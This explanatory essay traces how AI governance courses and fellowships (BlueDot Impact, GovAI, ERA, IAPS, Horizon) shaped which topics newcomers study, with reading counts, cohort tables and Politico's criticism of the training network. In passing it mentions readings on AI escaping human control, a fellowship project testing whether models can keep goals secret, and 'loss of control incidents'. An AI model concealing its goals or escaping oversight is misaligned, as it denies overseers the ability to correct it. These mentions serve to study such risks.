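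BlueDot Impact's *Career Advice* (2023) page lists slightly different times for the first seven weeks, including 20 more minutes of machine learning. Adding the participant's 75 minutes for week 8 gives a total of 707 minutes, of which the three policy weeks take 302. That is still 43%, so both sets of estimates give the same share. The participant had also added a paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to week 7. The counts here exclude it, and the participant's 60 minutes for that week probably do too, since BlueDot allowed 58 minutes without it.

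The course included 11 hours and 35 minutes of reading, eight discussions totalling 12 hours, and eight sessions with experts totalling about eight hours. A participant who attended everything would have spent over 60% of their course time talking or listening. A facilitator could have devoted a whole session to an article's weaknesses, or to something missing from the list, and the reading times would not reflect that.

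### Who wrote the readings

In the notes, 11 of the 41 items (27%) are credited to BlueDot, including one credited to AI Safety Fundamentals, the name under which BlueDot ran the course. The count of 41 includes an optional paper in week 7 and treats OpenAI's charter and company announcement as one item, as the participant did. Counting the two OpenAI documents separately or dropping the optional paper changes the share by less than a percentage point.

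Four of the 11 are careers guides, which a course provider might be expected to write. Outside the careers week, BlueDot accounts for 7 of 35 readings (20%), still a lot for an organisation that was about a year old. BlueDot explained one of the seven by saying that a good deal had already been written about AI governance and catastrophic risk, but that the work was scattered. A short synthesis would have saved participants from reading a dozen papers, but it also meant that they met other people's arguments as BlueDot had arranged them.

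Open Philanthropy's staff wrote four of the 41 readings in the 2023 list, or 10%. Three were by Karnofsky and one was by Luke Muehlhauser, who called Karnofsky his colleague in April 2023. All four were core readings, whereas the syllabus from about 2021 included the funder's staff only among its optional readings. GovAI had a smaller share than in that older syllabus, where it accounted for eight of the eleven core readings. At least three of the 41 readings had lead authors who worked at GovAI when they wrote them: Dafoe's agenda, a paper on frontier AI regulation by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, and Ben Garfinkel's survey of cryptographic technologies. Garfinkel was also one of three people BlueDot named as having advised on the course.

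The counts show who selected and assembled the text of the readings, but they are a rougher guide to whose ideas participants learned. Muehlhauser stated that his views were not Open Philanthropy's. BlueDot's main reading for week 2 consists largely of long excerpts from a 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues and from Dafoe's 2020 essay. In another reading, BlueDot credits ideas to Nick Bostrom, Paul Christiano, Dafoe, Muehlhauser and others.

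### Sorting the readings by topic

The table below puts each reading in one category according to its title, and uses the week's theme where a title could fit two.

| Topic | Readings | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and misuse | 9 | All of week 3 and four readings from week 2 |
| Technical primers | 7 | All of week 1 and the survey of cryptography |
| Careers | 6 | All of week 8 |
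| Standards and evaluations | 4 | All of week 4 |
| International agreements | 4 | Verification through monitoring of computing power, historical cases, models of cooperation, international institutions |
| Computing hardware and export controls | 2 | A primer on AI chips and an introduction to governing computing power |
| Company conduct | 2 | OpenAI's documents and Karnofsky's advice to companies |
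| Forecasting | 1 | Researchers' views of current and future AI |
| Other | 6 | AI in various countries, the deployment problem, competition for talent, the 12 policy ideas, slowing down AI, Dafoe's agenda |
| Work and the economy | 0 | |
| Discrimination and rights | 0 | |
| Privacy and surveillance | 0 | |
| Concentration of power | 0 | |
| Lower-income countries | 0 | |

Some of these placements could reasonably change. Yonadav Shavit's paper on verifying rules about AI training could go under hardware, because his method monitors computing power. Garfinkel's survey is in the week on treaties, though its title doesn't suggest that topic. BlueDot probably chose it because some cryptographic methods let one party prove a fact to another without revealing the data behind it. Remco Zwetsloot's *Winning the Tech Talent Competition* is in the week on how a coalition of countries could keep its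 lead, where BlueDot had mentioned immigration policy, though the title might suggest a paper about work.

Participants did read about most of the five subjects with zeros. In its week 2 overview of long-running catastrophic risks, BlueDot Impact discusses lost jobs, surveillance, inequality and the concentration of power. It describes mass unemployment mainly as one way a few people could gain too much power. It presents surveillance as a tool that could help a dictatorship last. The argument about jobs resembles one Dafoe made in 2020, when he told longtermists that such harms could make a larger catastrophe more likely.

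BlueDot devotes five sentences to discrimination. It explains that machine-learning systems have made biased recommendations about hiring, loans and jail, often because their training data reflected past bias or contained too few examples from some groups. It adds that people often consider these issues separately from catastrophic risks but that "it is helpful to be aware of them". Participants who read this would learn of the problem, but the titles of the next five weeks give no sign that they would study a remedy. A zero in the table therefore suggests that the course did not present a subject as a main problem, but the course may still have mentioned it.

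The optional readings were somewhat broader. BlueDot Impact's *Introduction to potential catastrophic risks from AI* page lists 11, including a request for arguments that AI safety is less important and several readings on how AI might escape human control. For week 4, *AI standards and regulations* adds an article on designing an AI ethics board. *Closing regulatory gaps through international agreements* includes syllabuses on international security and on China. Participants' five hours a week were already full, so probably few got through the optional readings.

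### A catastrophe that needs only one mistake

The final reading in week 3 connected the risks to the policies. In "Avoiding Extreme Global Vulnerability as a Core AI Governance Problem" (2022), BlueDot Impact argued that if AI systems became capable enough, a single well-intentioned organisation could cause a catastrophe by releasing a system it wrongly believed was safe.

Some arithmetic shows why the number of developers matters so much in this argument. If each of n developers independently has a probability p of releasing something catastrophic, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For illustration, if p is 2%, the risk is 2% with one developer but about 33% with 20. Reducing the number of developers from 20 to five cuts the risk to about 10%. Keeping all 20 but halving p cuts it only to about 18%.

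BlueDot gave four reasons why p might be high. A developer could misjudge the danger. It might cut corners because the first to succeed would take most of the market, or because it would receive the benefits while everyone shared the risk. It might also rush to beat a rival it expected to be reckless, which would give the rival a reason to hurry too. Because developers can push each other to rush in this way, the probabilities are not independent, and competition can raise all of them together.

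It also gave two reasons why many developers might have the chance to cause harm. People may learn to build a powerful system well before they learn to make it safe, and the ability to build one may spread quickly in the meantime. As evidence of quick spread, BlueDot cited OpenAI's language model GPT-3. About a year after it was announced, researchers at Huawei released a model of similar size, and about half a year later, roughly six developers had done so. BlueDot noted some researchers' objection that the Chinese models were mostly replications and performed much worse.

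Six kinds of solution follow from this account:

- Slow the spread of dangerous capabilities (non-proliferation).
- Make reckless releases costly through law, politics or public disapproval (deterrence).
- Help developers prove to each other that they are not taking dangerous risks (assurance).
- Make sure that they understand the dangers (awareness).
- Promise to share the gains, so that losing a race matters less (sharing).
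- Speed up research on safety.

The first three lead fairly directly to weeks 4 to 6 and to specific research questions, such as how to regulate a company that might misjudge its own system, or how a country could show that it was keeping to an agreement. Someone who started from wrongful loan decisions would have needed different questions, because a lender can harm thousands of applicants with an ordinary system that many other companies already use. Limiting the number of developers would not help those applicants.

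BlueDot wrote in a footnote that if governments or companies could restrain competition, developers' instinct for self-preservation might be almost enough to make them invest in safety. This depends on developers recognising the danger, and the first problem on BlueDot's own list was that a company might misjudge its system. BlueDot did not require readers to believe that safety was extraordinarily difficult, and it warned that its account might miss important things.

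Another difficulty is that having fewer developers gives each of them more power. BlueDot mentioned this in a parenthesis near the end, writing that some researchers feared excessive centralisation could lead to authoritarian rule or lock in bad values. A participant who thought this was at least as serious as an accident might have wanted a week of the course on it.

The week 2 overview had already linked risk to the number of people with a dangerous capability. In the passage BlueDot quoted, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that 30,000 people had the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They treated the chance of a deadly engineered pandemic as proportional to that number and warned that AI assistants could multiply it. On this view, people with the capability could cause harm deliberately or by mistake, and restricting access is an obvious response to both.

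### Twelve ideas from a funder

By 2023, some people in the field were ready to recommend policies. Muehlhauser had written about two years earlier that it was difficult to know which goals would help. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023), he proposed twelve policies that he thought would help. He wrote as an individual and disclosed that he sat on the board of Anthropic, an AI company, without pay or shares. He started from the possibility that transformative AI could cause human extinction. He generally thought the United States regulated too much, but he made an exception for AI because half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome.

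Most of his ideas would help governments monitor or control the most capable models and the computers that train them. The government would track advanced chips, require licences for large collections of them and for developing frontier models, and restrict the export of those models. Chips would need security features to show whether their owners were following the rules. Developers would have to protect their models from theft and submit them to safety tests, some by independent auditors. Large data centres would need a way to shut down quickly. He also wanted funding for research on safety and information security, reports of AI incidents, clearer liability for harm, and an exemption from competition law so that companies could cooperate on safety.

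These proposals fit together closely because each one concerns frontier models. Without records of where the chips were, for example, a developer could avoid a licence by training a model on undeclared computers. But a government that adopted all 12 could still have no new rule on police use of facial recognition, which may not need a frontier model.

Muehlhauser's article was much more cautious than a list of his ideas suggests. He said that nobody had examined any of the policies enough, that some could do more harm than good, and that his article should not convince anyone. A participant who had an hour for all of week 7 may have remembered the list better than the warnings.

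He also disagreed with parts of the course. He deliberately left out new international institutions because he had not seen a proposal that he expected to be both feasible and effective. He thought the United States should act first and then persuade other countries to follow. BlueDot gave international agreements a full week and 100 minutes. The course also included export controls on hardware, about which he had mixed feelings. There would probably be fewer of these differences if the funder's staff had dictated the list. The organisers seem more likely to have shared the funder's view of the problem and decided for themselves which solutions deserved time.

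### What was new in 2023

The first edition's author later removed its outline from the announcement because the outline had gone out of date. That could happen quickly. Of the 41 readings on the 2023 list, 20 are from 2023, so they can't have been on a 2022 list, at least in the same version. Another 12 are from 2022 and nine are older.

The policy weeks had the newest material. All four readings on standards and regulation were from 2023, as were nine of the 13 readings in weeks 4 to 6. BlueDot had told applicants in June that it would update the curriculum before the course began in mid-July. Participants in that round therefore read proposals that governments and companies were only beginning to consider. The course kept some older material, including Dafoe's agenda and general introductions to machine learning.

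In late 2021, the technical course's single week on governance assigned Dafoe's 2020 essay, Muehlhauser's account of Open Philanthropy's grants, a paper on cooperation between AI systems by Jesse Clifton, and part of Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world". Bostrom's hypothesis is that, at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it becomes much better at preventing this. None of these four works was a core reading in the 2023 governance course, but BlueDot's essay on global vulnerability drew on Bostrom's hypothesis, and its overview of catastrophic risks quoted Dafoe's essay and a later report that cited Clifton's paper.

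Someone who finished the course in September 2023 and began studying how to monitor computing power may have got the idea from Shavit's paper in week 6, but anyone following the field that year could have found the paper without BlueDot. The organisers chose from questions that researchers were already working on, and probably brought those questions to more people.

### From a reading to a job

BlueDot wanted participants to finish the course able to "make informed decisions" about their next steps. The final week's six readings covered AI strategy research, policy careers in the United States and Europe, work related to China, technical work for governance, and skills the field lacked. A participant interested in checking treaty compliance could look into technical work, while one interested in safety standards could consider a job in Washington or Brussels. The titles named only major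 AI powers, and someone hoping to work on AI policy in Kenya or Bangladesh would have had to adapt the advice.

At the end of his article, which was a reading for week 7, Muehlhauser asked people with useful skills, networks or money to fill in a short form if they wanted to develop or promote any of the 12 policies. He and some other Open Philanthropy employees could read the answers, so participants who finished the reading could directly tell staff at the field's largest funder which policies they wanted to work on.

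In the four weeks of project time, participants could produce the writing sample that such an employer or funder might ask for. After eight weeks of learning about AI governance, the participant who published the notes joined a project track on field-building, or how to bring more people into the field. Its further readings covered how foundations had built other fields, including public health.

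## 2018–2026: How research fellows are chosen and how they choose topics

In a four-week course project, a newcomer has time to write something short on a question that somebody else has framed. A research fellowship is often where people first choose a question and stay with it. GovAI, which left Oxford University in 2021, still tells applicants for its seasonal fellowship that its 2018 agenda helped to define the field. The fellowship grew from 12 people in 2022 to 24 in 2023, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023*, and to 74 in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

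Research fellows do "independent research on a topic of their choice", according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. But they choose it after passing a demanding selection process and meeting a supervisor, and by then they know who is likely to read the result.

### Getting in

For the winter 2027 cohort, GovAI accepted written applications until 12 July 2026, then asked the more promising candidates to take an automated abstract reasoning test of about 20 minutes. It scheduled a paid, remote work test for August, interviews and reference checks for September, and final decisions for October. Successful candidates work in London from 18 January to 9 April and earn £12,000.

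GovAI's 2026 job advertisement *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* reports nearly 20,000 applications a year for around 100 places, an acceptance rate of 0.5%. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* describes a more than 100-fold rise in applications over three years, so competition was much weaker a few years earlier.

When admission rates are this low, a difference of half a percentage point between two groups can change the makeup of a cohort. Suppose that half of 20,000 applicants want to study the field's canonical questions and half want to study something else. If GovAI admitted 0.75% of the first group and 0.25% of the second, 75 of the year's 100 fellows would work on canonical questions.

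GovAI's published selection criteria are quality of work, relevant expertise, judgement and team fit, and they name no preferred topic. But judgement includes the ability to prioritise between research directions, which a selector can hardly grade without some view of which directions deserve priority. A candidate who wants to study biased welfare systems might score well for a clear argument, or badly because the selector thinks the problem is less urgent. Team fit includes a serious interest in a career in AI governance, so someone who only wants three months' funding for one paper is at a disadvantage, whatever the paper is about.

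GovAI's career requirement for fellows has become less longtermist in tone. *Summer Fellowship 2024* sought people strongly considering careers on the "long-term implications" of AI. *Summer Fellowship 2025* changed the phrase to "lasting implications", and for 2027 GovAI wants people who hope to help decision-makers through the transition to advanced AI.

GovAI's list of useful backgrounds has moved closer to the canon, however. In 2024 and 2025, it included political science, public policy, economics, computer science, history, sociology, philosophy and law. For 2027, GovAI dropped the last four and added biosecurity, cybersecurity, China studies and risk management. GovAI says the list is not exhaustive, and lawyers presumably still apply. But the additions are subjects the field already studies, while a sociologist might have brought different questions.

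Some mentors elsewhere ask more directly whether applicants understand the risks. Aidan O'Gara, a grantmaker at Longview Philanthropy, also mentors fellows at MATS, a research training programme for AI safety. He asks for a "strong understanding of the AI x-risk worldview" (x-risk means existential risk), including informed views on the most important threats (MATS, *Aidan O'Gara*). People can understand a worldview without sharing it, but few would learn this one in that much detail unless they found it at least plausible.

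### From arrival to a finished paper

GovAI's research managers recruit supervisors from its staff and wider network and pair them with incoming fellows. A fellow therefore usually has a supervisor before settling on a proposal, though the pairing may reflect what the fellow wrote in the application. Fellows spend two weeks exploring the field and discussing ideas, then have ten weeks to carry out the project.

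GovAI expects its research managers to collect project suggestions from staff and its network while setting up each fellowship. Many of these may be for the Applied Track, where fellows do work other than research, but research fellows who haven't chosen a topic could use them too. Applicants can also see what earlier cohorts studied, because GovAI's call for applications links to their topics.

Once the project begins, the fellow meets a research manager every week. The manager looks after 10 to 15 people, keeps them on schedule and helps them look for jobs, while the supervisor comments on the work. GovAI also runs weekly seminars, Q&A sessions with experts, skills workshops and meetings where fellows discuss each other's unfinished work.

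A fellow's project may result in a report, white paper, journal article, opinion piece or blog post, but GovAI wants it to address an audience "relevant to AI governance". GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* describes the audience for the Washington version as one relevant to AI policy. A fellow who writes for an official responsible for testing AI models has a reason to choose a question about testing, even if the supervisor never mentions testing.

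In 2024, GovAI's fellows settled their proposals with input from their mentors and the director, Ben Garfinkel. By summer 2025, GovAI's description of this process no longer mentioned him. Over the same period, the programme moved from Oxford to London and its stipend rose from £9,000 to £11,000.

### Finding someone to supervise it

A fellow can propose any topic, but someone has to be able to supervise it. GovAI describes six main workstreams for 2025: risk management at frontier AI companies, threat modelling, US policy, the economics of AI, regulatory design, and the governance of AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks. A fellow who wanted to study whether language models help people make biological weapons would have found experienced researchers on the staff, but one who wanted to study police use of facial recognition would probably have needed an outside supervisor.

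The range of in-house expertise can change within a couple of years. In 2023 GovAI hired Sam Manning, its first staff researcher to focus on the effects of automating work. By 2025 economics was a separate workstream, whose researchers had estimated how many tasks language models could affect at US companies and had run a randomised trial of AI tools in legal work. If supervisors strongly influence topics, GovAI fellows should have chosen labour questions more often after Manning arrived. Growing public interest in AI and jobs could have had the same effect, so a better test would be whether any increase was concentrated among fellows supervised by economists.

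Growth has probably reduced the staff's direct influence. GovAI expanded its research team from 11 to 17 during 2025, and it had 74 fellows that year. Even if all 17 researchers had supervised two fellows each, 40 fellows would have needed someone else. GovAI predicted in its 2023 report that larger cohorts would require more outside supervision. Outside supervisors add expertise, but GovAI finds them through its own network. Former fellows can also join the staff, as the computing-hardware specialist Lennart Heim did.

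Funders can also affect supervision, but less directly. In the same report, GovAI called Open Philanthropy its largest funder to date and said it wanted a wider range of donors. Open Philanthropy's *GovAI general support 2024* records a further $2.5 million. General support helps fund the organisation whose staff supervise fellows, but GovAI decides whom to hire and what they should work on, and the funder does not have to approve any fellow's proposal.

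Fellows still have a good deal of freedom. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022) and *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) both describe some fellows as working in areas entirely new to them and others as extending their earlier work. Someone who arrives with a half-finished project needs fewer suggestions and can defend the topic more fully. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat who had served in Hong Kong and studied written Chinese, used his GovAI fellowship to study how Chinese online media discussed Western essays on transformative AI. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes this work in *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, which lists him in a later fellowship at IAPS. The essays were familiar in AI governance, but few other fellows could have read the Chinese discussion of them.

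### The Applied Track

GovAI designed the Applied Track for people who want jobs in areas such as communications, operations and programme management. GovAI and partner organisations pitch the projects for the *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*. The partners in summer 2026 included an AI governance group at the Oxford Martin School, Far.AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. GovAI's notice for summer 2027 also lists Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving among organisations that have submitted projects.

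On the Applied Track, a funder such as Coefficient Giving can therefore describe a piece of work it wants done, and a fellow on a GovAI salary can do it. On the Research Track, it might influence a topic through years of grants to organisations that employ supervisors. GovAI is open about the Applied Track arrangement, which resembles an ordinary internship, and applicants who dislike it can apply for the Research Track instead.

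GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* offered applicants "project(s) of their choice" if they could explain how the work would lead to a useful non-research career. Partners also submitted projects for that summer, so fellows may have chosen from a list, or some may have brought their own ideas. The description of the winter 2027 track no longer offered a free choice.

How much this matters for research depends on the task. Past fellows have organised events, developed an organisation's brand and automated its office work, which need not involve a research question. Others have written policy memos or designed a training programme for policymakers. A funder that pitched such a programme could influence what policymakers learn. GovAI does not say which partner each example came from, so it is unclear whether Coefficient Giving or Longview has ever pitched one.

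Some programmes let project leaders set research topics as well. *AI policy*, from the Future Impact Group (FIG), lists projects under the names of the people running them, so applicants who chose a leader largely chose a topic too. For example, Markus Anderljung of GovAI offered a project on delays in releasing AI models, and Suryansh Mehta of FIG and Longview wanted writers for memos to donors.

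### ERA and IAPS

ERA, a fellowship programme in Cambridge, sets the general subject in advance. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, fellows carry out a project on technical or governance measures "to mitigate the risks posed by frontier AI systems". Their mentors come from organisations including Cambridge University, the AI Security Institute, GovAI and Anthropic. In *Alumni outcomes*, ERA promises "significant scope to take ownership of a concrete research problem". This does not guarantee a free choice of topic, because a fellow can take ownership of a problem that a mentor suggested.

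An earlier Cambridge programme covered a wider range of risks. In 2022 the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) paid fellows to work on reducing existential risk for ten weeks, from July to September. Some of the mentors came from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CSER's *CERI Fellows 2022* (2022) describes two fellows who studied how companies could screen orders for synthetic DNA, a biosecurity topic outside ERA's current description.

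Open Philanthropy supported ERA in April 2024 and again in 2025. The 2025 grant of £1,876,458 (about $2.34 million) was for two fellowship programmes and a conference on technical AI governance. The figure is second-hand, from Longterm Wiki's *ERA*, which reproduces the funder's description of the grant.

IAPS, a think tank, runs a similar fellowship. Its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* offers $18,000 for three months of full-time work, or $24,000 for senior fellows, plus $3,000 for those based in Washington or London. Fellows work independently but meet a mentor and an IAPS manager every week. They can do research, draft briefings, organise meetings or review proposed legislation. IAPS wants people who hope to build a career in AI policy and address the "lasting implications of frontier AI".

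The first cohort of the IAPS fellowship, which finished in October 2024, had 12 fellows. The 2026 cohort has 28, ten of them senior. Many have worked in defence or national security, but IAPS also admitted Gabriela Ramos, who led UNESCO's work on a global agreement on AI ethics, and Michael Endrias, a law student with experience at the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project. These choices suggest IAPS does not reserve its places for people already working on the shared set of AI governance questions.

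Some fellows attend several programmes, which can make it difficult to say which one influenced them. IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* lists one fellow who had recently studied the evasion of chip export controls at Pivotal and another who was researching the governance of computing power at GovAI. Jamie Bernardi, in the first IAPS cohort, had been a GovAI fellow and a co-founder of BlueDot Impact. He had helped create a course that taught many of the canonical questions, so he almost certainly knew them before he joined IAPS.

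### Sorting the projects

The table below covers the first IAPS cohort and the governance fellows in ERA's two most recent summer cohorts. IAPS published a summary of what each fellow did. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* and *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* give project titles. Each fellow counts once, classified by the first piece of work listed for them in the IAPS summary or by their ERA project title. The count leaves out ERA's technical safety stream, which had nine fellows in 2025 and seven in 2026.

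| Topic | IAPS 2024 | ERA summer 2025 | ERA summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and misuse | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Standards and evaluations | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Computing hardware and export controls | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| International agreements | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Company conduct | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Forecasting | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Work and the economy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Discrimination and rights | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Privacy and surveillance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
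| Concentration of power | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower-income countries | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Careers and technical primers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 21 | 17 |

Several of these classifications are debatable. Christian Chung of IAPS worked on secure government purchasing of AI and on how countries might detect breaches of an AI treaty. Counting him under international agreements would give that category and standards four each. A 2026 ERA project tests whether models can keep goals secret, so it could go under loss of control instead of evaluations.

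The first four topics in the table were also the main subjects of weeks 2 to 6 of BlueDot's 2023 course. Of the 12 IAPS fellows, 11 chose one of these topics, as did 13 of the 21 ERA fellows in 2025 (62%) and 11 of the 17 in 2026 (65%). The 2023 course had no separate readings on work, discrimination, privacy, concentration of power or lower-income countries, and only four of the 50 fellows chose any of these subjects.

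The IAPS cohort's topics resembled the course's, but the fellows had other reasons for choosing them. Three fellows worked with The Future Society, another policy organisation. Two of them contributed to its work on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the third ran a public consultation before the AI summit in Paris. Another fellow prepared recommendations on guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. These fellows were responding to decisions that governments were about to make, and at least three did so as part of a host's existing work. This supports the idea that supervision affects topics, but the fellows may have accepted the placements because they already cared about European policy.

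All three cohorts are small. At ERA, international agreements fell from two of 21 projects to none of 17, but the drop could easily be luck. If each 2026 fellow had still had a 2 in 21 chance of choosing the subject, the chance that none would do so is (19/21)¹⁷, or about 18%. Four of ERA's 38 governance fellows chose one of the five subjects without readings. If IAPS fellows had been equally likely to choose one, a cohort of 12 would still have included no such fellow about 26% of the time.

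The IAPS cohort was the institute's first, but its fellows started more than a year after the release of ChatGPT, when many of these questions were already in the news. ERA fellows also respond to events. One technical project from summer 2026 is about lessons from "recent loss of control incidents".

### Two projects outside the usual questions

In summer 2025, Eugene Kim worked on a benchmark for breaches of the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. One for housing might ask a model to assess prospective tenants and check whether its answers change with their race or religion. AI governance researchers often use this method to test models for dangerous abilities, but housing discrimination, like wrongful loan decisions, does not require a frontier model.

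Yolanda Jinxin Ma's 2026 project was about China's role in global AI governance and what it means for the Global South (lower-income countries). The session on China in the student syllabus from about 2021 had dealt mainly with competition between states. Ma asked how countries that are not leading that competition are affected, since whichever power is ahead, they may have to live with rules and technology that larger powers develop.

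Each project combines a subject the field often studies with one it usually leaves aside, and the second fits the fellow's earlier career. Kim is a lawyer and engineer who has worked at a data protection authority. Ma spent nearly a decade at the United Nations Development Programme, where she built a programme covering more than 100 developing countries. Both were probably interested in these subjects before ERA gave them room to pursue them.

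The two projects on work are less alike. Jacob Schaal, who built an index of jobs' exposure to automation in 2025, was finishing a master's degree in economics. Mia Baker, who wrote recommendations for UK labour policy in 2026, had studied the ethics of AI and worked as a theatre producer. Her biography includes no earlier work on labour, so the topic may have been new to her. If so, a mentor may have suggested it, or she may have decided from the news that jobs mattered.

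### What a count can prove

The four unusual projects at ERA show that it does not confine its fellows to catastrophic risks, though its description of the fellowship might suggest otherwise. But the count does not show why the other 34 governance fellows chose their topics.

In 2022 the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, announced its first ten AI Accountability Fellows (Pulitzer Center, 2022). They were journalists with eight months to investigate AI in their own communities, and their proposals covered hiring, surveillance, social welfare, policing, migration and border control. These topics would fill several nearly empty rows in the table above. But the journalists had proposed their projects before the Center selected them, so it could have got these topics without changing anyone's interests.

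Selection may also explain part of the pattern at ERA and IAPS. GovAI is especially well placed to check for this effect, because many candidates narrowly miss a place after its tests and interviews, and it could ask them a year later what they are studying.

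## 2022–2025: Fellows in Washington and the criticism of the training network

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit launched in 2022, trains people to work in policymakers' offices, whereas GovAI, ERA and IAPS mostly train people to write for policymakers. It places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies for a year or two in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. By early 2026 it had placed more than 80 fellows and was preparing another 35, according to its *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship* advertisement.

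### How the fellowship works

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, got the idea for the fellowship while recruiting staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled meeting people who understood the technology very well but were risky to hire because they had no policy experience. Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to host the fellowship as a trial, and Zwetsloot set up a separate organisation after the first cycle.

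Fellows began with about ten weeks of part-time training. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, a notice for the second cohort, gives the expected workload as 7 to 10 hours a week, plus two weekends. The organisers wanted to improve fellows' writing and analysis, explain how government institutions work and help fellows identify suitable hosts. None of these aims was about which AI problems matter most, so the training seems closer to an induction for new civil servants than to BlueDot's course. Fellows bound for Congress took a three-week, full-time version with a partner organisation.

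The fellows then have to find a host. Under the rules for the second cohort, anyone who didn't find one within the matching period had to leave the programme, though all 15 finalists in the first year had found one. For 2027, according to Binghamton University, fellows still choose which hosts to approach, and Horizon offers introductions, comments on applications and practice interviews. The host decides whether to accept a fellow. Horizon can affect the outcome through its introductions, but it doesn't assign anyone to an office.

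Horizon pays its fellows' salaries, which in 2023 were a base of $105,000 a year for most fellows and $70,000 for recent graduates, with extra money for health insurance. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay people who work in Congress or the federal government. A senator's office can therefore get a full-time specialist without paying for one, and the specialist takes instructions from the office.

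### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Press reports put Open Philanthropy's initial grant at close to $3 million. The funder's grant page lists $2,869,940, awarded in January 2022, which is about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows. The total also covered grants to some of the hosts and the cost of running the programme, so not all of it was pay.

Ten of the 15 fellows went to think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. Several worked on biosecurity rather than AI. Open Philanthropy described one, Aurelia Attal-Juncqua, as a part-time doctoral student in health security who had previously worked on health policy at the National Academies. Her fellowship at the Center for Health Security continued her work in that field. Michael Yang went to the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on online privacy and civil rights, two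 subjects that received little attention in the early reading lists.

Horizon's later funding is harder to trace. Tax filings record $30.1 million in grants to it from 2022 to 2024. A single grant of $11.8 million, or 39% of the total, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from other donors. Moskovitz and Tuna's share could therefore be higher than 39%, but the filings don't show whether it is.

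### Politico's investigation

In October 2023, when Congress was considering its first major AI laws, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Its reporters used documents, interviews and Horizon's own website to establish several facts:

- Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Heinrich is a Democrat, and the other two are Republicans.
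- Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator who had proposed licences for developers of advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.
- Other current or former fellows worked for two congressional committees, three federal departments, and think tanks including CSET and RAND.
- At least two fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September.
- Open Philanthropy had told applicants that fellows in Congress would help to draft legislation and educate members on technology.

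Politico also reported that Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on subjects in which their backers had a stake. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares. Moskovitz said he would put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

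The larger criticism was that the network was steering Congress towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI already causes. Politico relied mostly on the opinions of outside experts for this claim. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown who had co-authored the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that Congress would give technology only brief attention. If he is right, time spent on extinction leaves less time for discrimination. A RAND spokesman replied that analysts can and should discuss both.

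One could test the charge by comparing the bills and hearings of offices that took a fellow with those of similar offices that did not, before and after the fellow arrived, but Politico did not do this. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was working on licensing. Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's AI fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chipmaking. The offices had reason to play down outside help, but nothing in the investigation contradicts their answers.

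Politico's clearest example of someone promoting a particular policy was Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher. In April 2023 he circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, which he claimed to have shared with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. That same month, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on AI risks, though RAND said the money had no bearing on its recommendations. This is evidence of how a think tank researcher can bring an idea to Congress, but Alstott did not depend on the fellowship to do so.

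The critics and the funder also disagreed about who would benefit from licences. Raji expected that only a few companies could afford them, which would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine argued that the rules would burden those companies most, because smaller developers built less dangerous systems and would not need a licence. Who benefits depends on where a law sets the threshold for needing a licence. If the law exempts every system well below the frontier, most small developers avoid the cost, but a new company that wants to compete at the frontier still has to pay it.

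### Did the organisers screen for beliefs?

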